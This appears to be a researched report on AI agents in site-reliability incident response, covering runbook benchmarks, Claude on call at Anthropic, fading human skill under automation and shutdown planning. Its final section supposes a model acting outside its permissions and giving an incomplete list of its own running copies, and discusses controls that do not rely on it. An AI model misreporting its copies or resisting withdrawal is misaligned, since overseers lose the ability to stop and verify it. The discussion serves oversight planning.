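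The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates the benefit for a typical task, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the instructions made no measurable difference. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the test, agents did worse with instructions on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drops were on tasks the model already did well and where the instructions conflicted with what it would have done without them.

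The benefit was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think models gain most where their training covered little of the specialist procedure. If so, an AI developer's private runbooks could give an agent a larger gain than the one in software engineering, since no public text describes the company's clusters and filters.

Even so, agents with human-written skills failed about half the tasks. They had usually opened the instructions, which means many of the failures happened after they had read them. Junior engineers have the same difficulty with runbook steps such as "drain traffic from the cluster".

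Breaking a troubleshooting guide into smaller operations helps an agent follow it. Mao and colleagues had a model convert each guide into a flow chart and its database searches into templates that the agent only had to fill in. They tested this on 80 real incidents at Microsoft, counting a run as successful only if the agent took the right path and reached the right conclusion. Using GPT-4.1, their system succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 71% for a standard agent reading the same guides. The standard agent often stopped halfway or wrote faulty searches.

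Small differences in accuracy at each step can produce a gap of this size. The average guide had nine steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 96.3% of the time finishes a nine-step guide correctly in 71% of cases, while one that gets each step right 99.4% of the time does so in about 94%.

Experienced engineers had thoroughly revised all 15 guides before the test, so the 94% partly reflects their work. The agent diagnosed faults but left repairs to people. Microsoft reports that a prototype used by more than 70 teams cut the median time to bring an incident under control by about 34%, but gives no comparison group.

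Agents do much worse when faults overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and ran the agent every two minutes. Linking a fault to its alerts, locating it and repairing it each earned a third of the credit. An agent that did the first two perfectly and repaired nothing would score 66.7, yet the best of ten methods scored 41.3. The agents rarely repaired faults in time, but each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and most human engineers would have failed too. In an earlier test with one fault at a time, the best agents fixed up to 78.5% of faults.

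### Procedures that models write

Agents do badly with instructions they have written for themselves in advance. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their combinations.

| Model and software | No skills | Skills written by people | Skills the agent wrote first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

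(The last column subtracts the reported losses from the first.)

Some agents never found the instructions they had written, some spent so much effort on writing that they had too little left for the task, and some followed wrong advice that was stated confidently. An agent that writes instructions before trying the task can only record information the model already has, so it is not surprising that those instructions add nothing.

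Results are better when the writer can learn from attempts. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. Its skills brought the success rate on the same benchmark to 60.7%, slightly higher than the 56.4% achieved with human-written skills. However, the benchmark can mark every attempt right or wrong within minutes, while a developer rarely gets such clear feedback after an incident and gets almost none for a rare emergency.

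An engineer can supply the missing feedback. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how one of its engineers worked through an incident with Claude turn by turn, then had Claude write up the investigation as a 617-line procedure. Claude also adds an entry to a file of lessons after each incident and reads that file before the next one. If a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the procedure. In one entry, Claude noted that the engineer had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before looking at the measurements. This form of the capture cycle takes little effort, and the entries come from real work while the details are fresh.

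*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a similar 17-week trial with a team of eight engineers at Amazon's cloud business. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 commented on each of 232 incident tickets. In the second half of the study, the agent also compared its first assessment with the actual solution and suggested edits to the runbook, which engineers could accept or ignore.

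The engineers liked it and wanted to keep it, but the measurements show no clear benefit. The average time to resolve an automatic alert fell from about 13 days in the third week to less than one in the eighth, then rose again to eight days or more for two weeks in the second half. The runbooks grew longer throughout, the opposite of what Rees wanted for playbooks, and by the researchers' rough measures they became neither better organised nor more specific. They had started growing before the agent suggested any edits, so its edits can't account for all of the growth.

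### Engineers who work with Claude

*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk by Palcuie, is a candid account of using a model in incident response. Palcuie works at Anthropic, where his job is to keep Claude available to users. He says he often consults Claude before his own dashboards, but his answer to the title's question is no, at least for now.

Palcuie considers Claude far better than people at gathering information. On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. It traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images, sent by about 200 accounts. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

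Claude is less reliable at diagnosis. Its servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed in the KV cache. If they lose the cache, they have to process the text again, and requests appear to double on the graph just as errors start. Palcuie says that Claude concludes from this graph every time that demand has risen and the company needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. He could add the correction to its standing instructions, but he expects it would still confuse correlation with cause in the many situations the correction didn't cover. He also worries that new colleagues will believe the wrong diagnosis.

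Runbooks written for people have the same limit. Palcuie himself distrusts the graph because he has seen this outage many times.

Anthropic's other account is more positive. Claude is the first responder when the company's systems for building and testing code fail, and it posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Anthropic published this account on its product site, with instructions for customers who want the same setup. The company gives no error rate, though the engineer admits that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time". The work also seems more forgiving of mistakes than Palcuie's. In the article's main example, Claude traced 44 missing tests to a setting somebody had changed that morning, and a colleague simply changed it back.

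If the same model writes the first report in every incident, its mistakes affect every shift. An engineer who has read "this is a capacity problem" will find it harder to consider other causes. A team could ask the agent for two competing explanations with the evidence for each, or have the engineer write down a guess before opening the report, either of which takes a minute or two.

Using agents for paperwork is less risky. Palcuie calls shift handovers probably the least complicated use, because the agent only has to summarise what the outgoing engineer has already typed. He is warier of postmortems. Claude produces a readable draft but tends to name a single cause, and it has no information about why, for example, nobody tested the backup database. His team therefore tells it to mark a gap wherever it is unsure, and treats the document as unofficial until people have filled the gaps.

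### The practice that people lose

Palcuie worries most that an engineer who approves Claude's fix learns little from the incident. Junior staff would no longer practise on easy faults, and senior staff would feel less pressure to remove the causes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can, partly because they think people are unreliable, and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor a system that rarely fails, which people can't do well for long, and take over when it fails. Handling an abnormal situation takes more skill than usual, but the operator's skills have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned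 that the first people to supervise an automated system have skills from running it by hand, which their successors will lack.

This could happen quickly. Suppose a hypothetical team of eight engineers handles 100 incidents a year, 90 of them routine, so each engineer gets about 12. If an agent takes over 85 of the routine ones, 15 remain, or about two per engineer, and most of those are hard. To give each engineer six incidents a year, the team would have to take back 33 routine ones from the agent and accept that some repairs will be slower.

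A study of doctors provides some evidence that skill can fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that began using AI in the procedure at the end of 2021. According to Scimex, the researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%, before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, afterwards.

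The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, as Zhou (2025) notes in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, and the patients may have differed in ways other than age and sex. All four centres adopted the tool, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and only speculated that overreliance was part of the cause.

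The study covered about six months, which is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have looked less carefully because they were used to having the software's help, a habit that could perhaps be reversed quickly. Spotting a growth on a screen is also unlike diagnosing a failed cluster. The study makes Bainbridge's worry more credible for AI tools, but it doesn't show how fast a developer's engineers would lose their skills.

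### Stopping a model without a model's help

Lost skill matters most when people can't use the agent at all. Part of Palcuie's job is to fix Claude when it goes down, without using Claude. An emergency plan that needs a working model fails the same way OpenAI's rollback did in December 2024, when the repair tools depended on the system that had broken.

Withdrawing a model because of its behaviour is harder still. Suppose staff suspect that a model has been acting outside its permissions and ask an assistant built on it to list every running copy. The list could be incomplete because of an ordinary mistake or because the suspected fault also affects what the model reports, and staff can't tell which from the list. A related model may not be a much better check, because models that share data and training methods can share faults. A model from another developer would be more independent, but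 the company would have to expose confidential systems to it during an emergency.

A developer therefore needs a shutdown procedure that people can carry out with every AI assistant switched off. Staff can use an ordinary script to end the jobs, since typing each command by hand would be impractical with thousands of them. The script does the same thing each time, and staff can read and test it beforehand. Ordinary software should also keep the inventory of copies, and staff should confirm the shutdown from network traffic and processor load instead of asking the model.

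Such a procedure becomes harder to maintain as models do more of the engineering. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and people can't remember how a system works if they barely had time to read its code. A drill without AI assistants would show whether anyone can still find the right cluster. The team could run it with its newest engineers, who have never done the job without assistants.

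The case against excluding models is that people are slow. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the right runs, and an agent might have searched the logs in minutes. A developer could keep much of that speed by letting a model add to the list of jobs to pause but never remove any. OpenAI's planned software, which would end a run when nobody answers a page, would fit this rule. A faulty model could then cause needless pauses, but it couldn't persuade staff to skip a necessary one.
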